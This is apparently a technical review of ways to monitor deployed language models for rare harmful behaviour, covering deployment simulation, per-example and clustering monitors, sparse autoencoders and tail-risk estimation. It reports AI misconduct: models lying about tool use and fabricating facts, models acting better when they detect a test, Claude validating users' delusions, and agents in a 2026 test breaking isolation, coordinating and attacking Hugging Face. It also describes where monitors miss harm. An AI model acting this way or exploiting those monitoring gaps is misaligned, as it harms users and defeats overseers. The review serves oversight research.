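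2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use graders to check each reply for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit to look for new kinds.
4. Treat the share of replies with each misbehaviour as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results.

The researchers applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests for nine kinds of forbidden content, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

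In 13 cases, the rate of some type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the test using difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the test's six errors concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed any of the difficult prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change. The simulation's lead is smaller if these three cases are excluded, with nine of ten correct against seven of ten. It is also smaller across all 27 changes, large and small, with 20 correct against 16.

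It also predicts the rates themselves fairly well. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. These are four of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
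|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, since the rate had more than tripled. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, and they became more common. Over all 20 behaviours, it was no better on the researchers' main measure than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model, but it beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about those large changes, although nobody can tell before release which behaviours will change that much.

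In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The habit first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release, and the automated audit found the habit without anyone telling it what to look for. This result is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour is fairly common.

Finding a behaviour was easier than predicting its rate. GPT-5.4's actual rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The rates should have matched those in actual use, but for the worst forecasts they didn't. The simulated environment therefore differed from the real one, probably because the researchers ran the model through different software. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment,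 the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Conversations that use tools are hard to copy this way, because a web page or a folder of code may have changed since the conversation took place. For coding agents, the researchers used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. When this model had the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to online services, another model misclassified the simulated transcript as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

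Simulated conversations look less like tests than conventional tests do. When asked to tell test conversations from real ones, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each of six groups of conventional tests. This is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users.

The researchers also calculated how common a new behaviour would have to be for their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations to find it. They assumed the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, but a behaviour just below the 0.003% rate could still occur almost 29,000 times a day if the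 model gave a billion replies daily.

### How accurate per-example monitors are

The calculation at the start of this section assumed a monitor that catches 80% of harmful conversations with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In several recent studies, monitors had lower detection rates, even at higher false-alarm rates.

Catching a harmful request adds little if the model would refuse it anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set seven monitors to each flag 1% of harmless requests, then tested them on 647 harmful requests in several wordings. Four of the monitors read the text and three used the model's activations. The monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. On the wordings that the model answered most often, the best monitor caught only about half of the answered requests.

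Combining several monitors hardly helped, because they tended to miss the same requests. But after Karne trained one of the text monitors on requests in different wordings, it caught 89% of answered requests, up from 24%.

Mishra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about activation monitors, using reworded requests and 15 open models. At the same false-alarm rate, monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of the harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. But most of the advantage came from detecting the model's inclination to refuse, including refusals that the automatic labels had missed. Such a monitor is of little use when the model has no inclination to refuse. Activations from the end of the user's request depended less on the model's decision, but monitors that used them were less accurate.

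Clustering can help reveal harmful conversations even when a model and its monitors have the same blind spots. Clio groups conversations by topic, and this step does not depend on detecting harm. A person may then see a harmful cluster that no classifier flagged, provided that there are enough similar conversations and the summaries mention what makes them harmful.

Agents are harder to monitor than chatbots. Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025). They gave the models 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and 52 ordinary harmful requests, such as writing fake news. Four language models acted as monitors. On average, they caught 94% of the ordinary harmful requests but only 77% of the computer tasks. A single step in a computer task, such as copying photographs to another folder, often looks harmless. Monitors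 usually did better when they could read the agent's reasoning as well as its commands.

Tian and colleagues also tried hierarchical summarisation, the method that Anthropic uses to combine many interactions into one report. An early version of their paper reported an improvement of no more than 4%. The September 2025 version, which includes a newer monitor, reported up to 13%. The researchers measured only how many harmful tasks the monitors caught, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and neither figure is enough to judge how useful the method is.

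Akpinar and colleagues' cascade caught 76% of the target behaviours, averaged over the eight types, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Using the language model for every reply caught slightly more (78%), but only 80% of the alarms were correct. The researchers chose test replies in which these behaviours were fairly common. The behaviours are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so the share of correct alarms there could be very different.

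Akpinar and colleagues propose to collect a per-example monitor's alarms over time and look for patterns, rather than treat one alarm as evidence of harm. The alarms then serve as data for a group-level monitor. A single affectionate reply may be harmless, but dozens over several weeks may encourage a lonely user to depend on the model. In a set of long conversations involving delusions, the detected behaviours tended to occur together and to persist from one reply to the next, much more than they would by chance.

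### Agents that work together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

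The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too many to read. They used language models to sort the messages into categories and plotted how many messages in each category the agents sent per hour. At the height of the attack, about 60% of the messages and files related to it. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during that period, over 90% quickly joined in.

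The investigators also grouped the assignments that one leading agent had given to others into six categories, such as tampering with records and attacking Hugging Face. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this agent, directly or through others, a pattern that nobody could have found by reading a single transcript.

A per-example monitor might still have been more useful. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a monitor that read this reasoning could have raised an alarm from one transcript. The attack took off on 11 July and the investigators first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, so their analysis of how the agents had organised themselves came much too late to stop the agents.

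The investigation was also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computation, or roughly $300 per transcript, whereas Clio cost about $0.0005 per conversation. The comparison is unfair to the investigators, since their transcripts were extremely long and the money also paid for experiments and for analysing the messages. But it suggests that Clio's low price for short chats is a poor guide to the cost of monitoring agents. The investigators also say the AI agents that helped them were often unreliable, and they had to merge two categories that their classifier could not tell apart.

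Messages between agents can look harmless individually but together lead an agent to break a rule. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) looks for the messages responsible by removing them from an agent's context, alone and in combination, and measuring how much this lowers the probability that the agent takes the prohibited action.

As with redundant training examples, testing messages one at a time can miss their joint effect. In one set of constructed conversations, any one of three messages was enough to persuade the agent. Removing only the message with the largest individual effect left a violation rate of 99%, while removing the group selected by Chidichimo's method lowered the rate to 10%.

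The method can also give a warning before the agent acts. In two simulated workplace tasks, 98% of its warnings were correct, compared with 72% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which read the same messages and rules. But when ordinary monitors had access to the action itself, almost all their alarms were correct. Chidichimo's method is therefore most useful when an action would be hard to undo. It can only test for actions specified in advance.

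### Comparisons on the same traffic

No published study appears to compare group-level and per-example monitoring on the same traffic at equal cost. Tian and colleagues come closest. They tried hierarchical summarisation and step-by-step monitoring on the same tasks, but didn't match the costs or report false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues applied Clio and Anthropic's classifiers to the same conversations, but had no independent count of the harmful ones. Akpinar and colleagues compared only methods that judge single replies, and Williams and colleagues compared tests that used different prompts.

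A fair comparison would start with ordinary traffic and add harmful conversations whose number and type the researchers know. Some would be isolated cases, and others would belong to schemes spread over many accounts. Each approach would get the same amount of computation and reviewer time, and the researchers would record what it found and how long it took. They should report results for the two kinds of harm separately, because a single total would depend mostly on how many of each they had added.

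## How rare harmful behaviour is lost

Suppose that in one conversation per million, a chat model tells someone with heart attack symptoms to rest at home. If it has a billion conversations a day, it gives this advice 1,000 times a day. An analyst who samples the conversations, clusters them and reads descriptions of the clusters can lose these cases at every step.

### Sampling

A random sample of a million conversations contains one such case on average. If $p$ is the prevalence and $n$ the size of the sample, the chance of at least one case is

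$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np},$$

which is 63% here. One case rarely reveals a pattern, though, and the chance of ten or more is only about 1 in 10 million. Williams and colleagues, who assumed that their audit needed ten examples, could expect to detect only behaviours at least 30 times as common as this one.

A larger sample solves this problem fairly easily. Sampling 3 million conversations gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and sampling nearly 16 million gives a 95% chance of finding at least ten. The larger of these samples would cost about $7,700 at Clio's 2024 prices.

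If the sample contains no cases, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the prevalence. The limit is the value of $p$ at which a sample of $n$ conversations would have only a 5% chance of containing no cases. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$. Finding no cases in a million conversations is therefore compatible with a prevalence of three per million, or 3,000 dangerous replies a day. If the grader detects only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6,000 a day.

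The rule also requires that every conversation could have entered the sample. Developers often exclude some for privacy or technical reasons. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats and every conversation with an attached file. If a model gave the dangerous advice only to people who attached a reading from a heart monitor, a sample of any size with these exclusions would contain no cases.

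### When k-means isolates a rare group

Collecting more conversations does not help with clustering, because the result of k-means depends on a group's share of the data. The full billion conversations contain 1,000 cases, but that is still only one in a million.

k-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between the inputs and the centres of their clusters. Suppose $n$ inputs form $k$ clusters of equal size, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in the direction where it spreads most. A rare group, with a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, has joined one of these clusters and lies at a distance $\Delta$ from its centre. Now suppose the algorithm has one more centre to place:

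- **Isolating the rare group** saves about $\Delta^2$ for each of its $\varepsilon n$ members, or $\varepsilon n \Delta^2$ in total.
- **Splitting an ordinary cluster in half** saves less per member but affects far more members. If the cluster follows a bell curve, the two halves have their means at $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma \approx 0.8\sigma$ on either side of the old centre. This saves $(2/\pi)\sigma^2 \approx 0.64\sigma^2$ for each of the $n/k$ members.

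Isolating the rare group saves more when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{0.64\,\sigma^2}{k\,\Delta^2}.$$

The number of inputs cancels out, but the distance matters a great deal because it is squared:

| Distance of the rare group | Smallest share isolated with 1,000 clusters | Clusters needed to isolate one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 160 per million | 160,000 |
| 5σ | 25 per million | 25,000 |
| 10σ | 6 per million | 6,400 |
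| 25σ | 1 per million | 1,000 |

At two minutes per description, reading about 160,000 clusters would take one person roughly 660 eight-hour days.

These figures assume that clusters have the same size and shape. Real clusters vary, and they usually become tighter as their number grows, which makes the right-hand column too pessimistic. The formula also ignores how the rare group shifts the centre of the cluster it joins. Including this shift would raise the threshold at 2σ from 160 to about 190 per million.

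Other assumptions are too optimistic. k-means often stops at a grouping that is not the best one. If it starts from 1,000 inputs picked at random, the chance that any of them belongs to a group that makes up one in a million inputs is 0.1%. The harmful cases may also be scattered across dozens of tiny groups instead of one, for example if a model gives bad advice about heart attacks, strokes and poisonings in a dozen languages.

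Harm that resembles ordinary use is therefore the first to be lost. If a model threatened its users, those conversations might lie far from all others. But if it told someone having a heart attack to rest, that conversation would lie among thousands about indigestion and pulled muscles, where advice to rest is often right. If the analyst clusters summaries of what users asked for, as Clio often does, the dangerous conversations may have the same summaries as the harmless ones. The distance between them is then zero, so adding more clusters can't separate them.

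### Concepts too rare for an autoencoder

An analyst who counts how often each latent of a sparse autoencoder activates could find the harmful conversations with a single latent for "advises against urgent care", even if those conversations don't lie far from the others. However, the autoencoder may not have such a latent.

Whether a concept gets its own latent depends strongly on how often it appears in the autoencoder's training data. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites autoencoders trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. Even the largest, with 34 million latents, covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list every borough.

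As a rule of thumb for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, an autoencoder had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were ever active. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million of these latents, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens.

Suppose the average conversation has 1,000 tokens and the dangerous advice takes up ten of them. At one case per million conversations, the advice accounts for one token in 100 million. By the rule of thumb, an autoencoder trained on this traffic would need about 100 million active latents for an even chance of having one for the advice. This estimate is rough because the rule comes from counts of single words, not behaviours.

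Information can be present even when no single latent represents it. Latents for chest pain, reassurance and rest might all be active in the dangerous conversations, and together they could identify many of them. But the analyst would have to know which combination to look for.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how a feature's frequency affects whether autoencoders recover it, using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built the activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the same number of latents as there were features. When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When the frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, it recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. Three other designs recovered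 7% to 9%, but rarity can't be their only problem, since they recovered almost nothing even when frequencies were equal.

When some features were rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs still accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. Rare features contribute very little to that variance, so an autoencoder can miss most of them and still appear to work well.

### Autoencoders for rare concepts

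One remedy is to train the autoencoder on text where the concept is more common. Muhamed and colleagues start with a small set of examples, search a large body of text for similar passages, and continue training an existing autoencoder on what they find. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens of examples to 13.9 million. The resulting autoencoder had latents for a larger share of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general text.

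They also changed the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours common concepts. Their *tilted* loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $t$ sets the emphasis on large losses. If three examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 9, the average is 3, but the tilted loss approaches 9 as $t$ grows. Training then concentrates on the example that the autoencoder handles worst. This covered more rare words, although in a small test it slightly raised the average error.

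The evidence that such autoencoders are useful is less convincing. Muhamed and colleagues took a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, and removed the latents that made it rely on gender. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was 76.0% with a general autoencoder and 88.5% with a specialised one. When they also retrained the classifier, the difference shrank to half a percentage point. Gender is a common concept in biographies, so the test provides little evidence about rare harm.

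Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the original autoencoder unchanged and train a small second one to predict its errors on a chosen kind of text. Adding the two outputs raised the variance explained on chemistry texts from 57% to 72%, and on Russian texts from 46% to 73%, with almost no effect on general text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also supports specialisation. It compares autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 9B and reports that, on clinical text, general ones leave unexplained more structure that they could in principle have captured. But these results all measure reconstruction, so they are weak evidence that the autoencoders found the right concepts.

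The amount of text needed is another obstacle. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each subject. If a model gave 1,000 dangerous replies about heart attacks a day, each 1,000 tokens long, even a developer who found every one would need almost three years to collect that much. Medical text in general is plentiful, but an autoencoder trained on it might learn latents for heart conditions without learning one for bad advice about them.

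Specialisation also requires somebody to have noticed the harm already, because the method starts from examples of it. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of these initial examples.

### Names and averages

A rare behaviour can also be lost when a model describes the clusters. Suppose all 1,000 dangerous conversations are in a cluster of a million conversations about minor pains. Clio's naming model reads 50 random summaries from the cluster, and the chance that even one of them is of a dangerous conversation is only about 5%.

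Average scores don't help either. If Clio gave every dangerous conversation a concern score of 5 and every other conversation a 1, the cluster's average would be only 1.004.

Tamkin and colleagues call Clio "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", and list this among its fundamental limitations, which better models would not remove. They also say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, so a map with no worrying clusters is not evidence that a model is safe.

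The analyst could find all 1,000 by counting the conversations with a concern score of 5 instead of averaging the scores. But this count comes from grading each conversation separately and doesn't need the clusters.

### Screening before clustering

The main remedy is to use a per-example monitor first and cluster only the conversations it flags. If the screen catches a share $r$ of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, a prevalence of $p$ becomes

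$$p' = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

With $r$ = 90% and $f$ = 0.1%, a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 rises to about 0.9%. The prevalence of the advice about heart attacks rises from 1 to about 900 per million, well above the threshold of 160 to 190 per million for a group at a distance of 2σ.

In a billion conversations, this screen would flag 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones. If k-means divides the flagged conversations into 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has about 1,000 conversations, so the dangerous ones could form a cluster of their own. But many of the harmless ones will resemble the dangerous ones, which makes the two groups harder to separate. Clustering summaries of the model's advice instead of the user's request would help.

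For very rare behaviour, the false-alarm rate $f$ matters more than the recall $r$. Halving $f$ nearly doubles the prevalence among the flagged conversations, while raising $r$ from 90% to 100% increases it by only about a tenth. A developer who wants to discover a pattern can tolerate missing some cases, as long as the screen doesn't miss a whole type of case.

The screen has to run on most of the traffic, because even a sample of a million conversations would contain only one case on average. Activation monitors and small classifiers are useful here because they take little compute to run.

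A screen can also select conversations by subject instead of by harm, as Anthropic's did before the 2024 elections. Tamkin and colleagues used the same approach for conversations in which Claude operated a computer. Such a screen requires a guess about where harm might occur, but not about what the harm will be. If one user in 1,000 mentions chest pain, clustering only those conversations could raise the prevalence of the dangerous advice to about 0.1%, roughly as much as the screen for harm does. It would miss people whose heart attacks cause nausea or an aching jaw but no chest pain.

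### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, screened conversations before clustering them, in order to study how Claude might disempower its users. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, replaces their own value judgements or leads them to act against their values. A single conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They took 1,499,397 random conversations from one week in December 2025 and processed them in four steps:

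1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of disempowerment potential and for four risk factors, such as emotional vulnerability.
3. The larger model described the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Clio's method clustered these descriptions and summarised the clusters.

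The main rates were low, but they correspond to many people at the scale of a popular chatbot:

| Finding | Share of all conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability of the user | 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

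In one cluster, Claude told users that coincidences and technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, it agreed with users who believed they were prophets or gods. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them to partners or relatives, and regretted it at once.

Discarding 93% of the conversations raised the share with severe potential to distort reality from 0.076% to only about 1%. Most of the concentration came from the larger model's ratings, because the researchers clustered only conversations it had rated moderate or severe. For distortions of reality, 7,200 such conversations formed 132 clusters, averaging 55 conversations each, or about 36 per million of the original sample. According to the condition above, k-means with 1,000 clusters would have isolated a group of that size from the unscreened conversations only if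 it lay more than four standard deviations from the centre of its neighbours.

Clustering the flagged conversations can also reveal behaviour that is close to the screen's target but that the ratings were not designed to find. The researchers were looking for users who treated Claude as an authority, for example by calling it "Master". Some clusters instead contained misclassified conversations in which users required Claude to call *them* "Master".

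Sharma and colleagues say their results are not precise estimates. The larger model's rating matched a person's in 74% of 350 test ratings and was within one level in 96%. Moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, so wrongly rating even a small share of them as severe would considerably inflate the severe rate. But the figures for users who adopted distorted beliefs or acted against their values are probably too low, since many such users would never mention it to Claude.

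Even this study would have been too small for the heart attack example, because at one case per million its sample would have contained one or two cases.

### What a screen misses

Sharma and colleagues tested their screen on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. It discarded about 12% of those that the larger model classed as moderate or severe on any of the scales. This is a good result, but it may not hold for ordinary traffic, because the two populations clearly differ. The screen kept 22% of the rated conversations but only 7% of the ordinary ones. The test also could not detect cases that both Claude models missed.

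Measuring such losses directly is very hard for rarer behaviour. If a screen misses 100 of the 1,000 dangerous replies about heart attacks, those 100 are among nearly a billion discarded conversations. An auditor sampling at random would have to check about 30 million of these for a 95% chance of finding one. A more efficient method, such as importance sampling, would need fewer checks because it draws likely cases more often and corrects for doing so.

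Some harmful behaviour is lost because of how a study defines harm. The screen in the disempowerment study also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower such users. This is reasonable for their question, but it means the study doesn't cover, for example, someone who uses Claude to manipulate a partner. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see dependence that developed over many short chats.

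Harms that nobody has thought of are the hardest to find. A screen for bad medical advice will not flag conversations in which a model quietly inserts security flaws into software, and clustering the flagged conversations cannot recover the ones the screen discarded. A developer can keep a random sample of unscreened conversations, but sampling and clustering are then as likely to miss a rare harm as they would be with no screen.

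Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by exploring conversations before they wrote their rating instructions. They had a model summarise anything related to power and autonomy in conversations that users had rated, then clustered the summaries to help decide which kinds of disempowerment to measure. User-rated conversations may contain more problems than ordinary traffic, so they are a sensible place to look. But a developer who examined only the complaints could easily have missed this harm, because users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

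## Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Even a random sample of a million conversations gives only a rough idea of how common a one-in-a-million behaviour is. Several methods estimate such small probabilities from a few hundred or a few thousand replies, but they don't all estimate the same probability.

### Rare prompts and rare replies

A chat model's reply depends on the prompt that someone happens to send and on chance, because chatbots usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to prompt $x$. The prevalence of harmful replies in a population of prompts $D$ is the average

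$$P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,p(x)\,].$$

A prevalence of one in a million can arise in different ways. One user in 1,000 might mention chest pain, and the model might tell one in 1,000 of those users to rest at home. Or one prompt in a million might have an unusual wording that always leads to this advice.

If researchers fix a prompt about chest pain and study the possible replies, they can detect a bad reply that the model rarely gives to that prompt. They will miss a bad reply triggered by unusual wording unless they happen to try that wording. If they vary the prompts and look only at the model's most likely reply to each, they can detect the reply triggered by unusual wording but not the rare one.

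### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) accounts for both kinds of chance. It calls $p(x)$ the *elicitation probability* of a prompt. Even if 1,000 test prompts produce no harmful reply, some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others. The paper uses the highest ones to forecast what would happen with many more prompts from the same source.

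Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ prompts. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, $\psi(n) = -\log(-\log Q(n))$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$-\log n = a\,\psi(n) + b .$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend the line to a larger $n$, and convert the score back with $Q(n) = \exp(-e^{-\psi(n)})$. Under this formula, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor every time $n$ grows tenfold.

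For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts is therefore forecast to produce a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts.

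Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For most of the tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling any replies. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for much larger sets, up to about three orders of magnitude larger. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

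| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. But 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must have raised the average. The line underestimated this probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This is an important advantage because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

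One sentence is a poor substitute for all the ways a model could word the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers checked sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for a key term. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude. But they sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt, too few to measure very small probabilities, so there was less room for large errors.

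Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, while Jones and colleagues tested only three. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model. The researchers suggest running it continuously on a deployed model, where a rise in the highest elicitation probability could warn developers before a failure occurs. Developers could also update the forecast as the traffic changed.

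### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fix the prompt and estimate $p(x)$ with *importance sampling*. They sample replies from a related, less safe model, which gives harmful replies more often, and then reweight them to correct for the difference. If $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the sampled replies, the estimate is

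$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i),$$

where $p_{\text{target}}$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and the less safe model give to a reply, and $h$ is 1 if a grader judges the reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose only one harmful reply is possible, and its probability is 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 5 under the less safe one. Among 500 replies from the less safe model, about 100 will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability under the original model. The typical error is about 9%. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including the harmful reply.

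The method works less well when the less safe model rarely gives some of the original model's harmful replies. Suppose the original model has two harmful replies, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The less safe model gives A 20% of the time but B only once in 10,000 replies. Most sets of 500 replies from the less safe model will include A many times but not B, so the estimate will be about half the true value. In roughly one set in 20, B will appear with a weight of 0.5, which makes the estimate about ten times too high. The estimates are correct on average over many sets, but the estimate from a single set will almost always be too low or too high.

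Pushing a model towards a rare behaviour can concentrate it on a few easily found examples, which makes the estimates highly variable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) identifies this as a general difficulty.

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Importance sampling matched the estimates from these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and the researchers report that 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

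The evidence is weaker when the true probability of a harmful reply is about 1 in 10,000 than when it is higher. At that probability, a sample of 10,000 replies contains one harmful reply on average and often none. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose large sample contained no harmful replies. For the remaining requests at this probability, the reference figure from the large sample would be about 60% too high on average, so it can't show precisely how accurate importance sampling is.

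Perhaps the study's most important finding for populations is that the probability of a harmful reply can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Another model paraphrased each request in 25 ways that were not designed to get around the safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful reply rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst paraphrase. If the other 24 paraphrases had stayed at one in a million, the average would still have been 0.8%, almost entirely because of one wording. An accurate estimate for a single prompt can therefore be a very poor guide to how common the behaviour is across a population of prompts.

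To cover more prompts, the researchers used their estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but both groups could contain paraphrases of the same request, so results for new requests would probably be harder to predict.

Importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues use it, also requires access to the model's weights. Developers have this access to their own models, but most outside evaluators do not.

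### Reaching the tail in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called RareTrap to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive replies, which waste computation. RareTrap needs only the model's prompts and replies. It varies the prompts, and for open models it takes only the most likely reply to each.

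The idea is to replace one very small probability with a product of larger ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each a special case of the one before, then

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

To estimate how often replies reach 20,000 tokens, the procedure is:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each reply.
2. Set a threshold that the longest 10% of the replies reach, and keep the prompts that led to them.
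3. Create new prompts by making small random changes to the ones kept, and accept a change only if the reply still reaches the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again, counting repeats.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the replies reach 20,000 tokens.
5. Multiply the proportions from all the stages.

For OLMo 3 7B, the first threshold was 479 tokens and the second was 992. About 38.5% of the replies in the last stage reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 ≈ 0.4%. This took 2,800 replies. Ordinary sampling would have found about 11 cases in that many replies, so the gain was modest. The gain was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. RareTrap estimated a probability of about 1 in 3,000 from 3,700 replies, in which ordinary sampling would have found about one case.

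Eshra and colleagues say their results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment, because the prompts are artificial. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses an auxiliary language model's embeddings to convert them into a 40-token string, which need not form a sentence that a person would write. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

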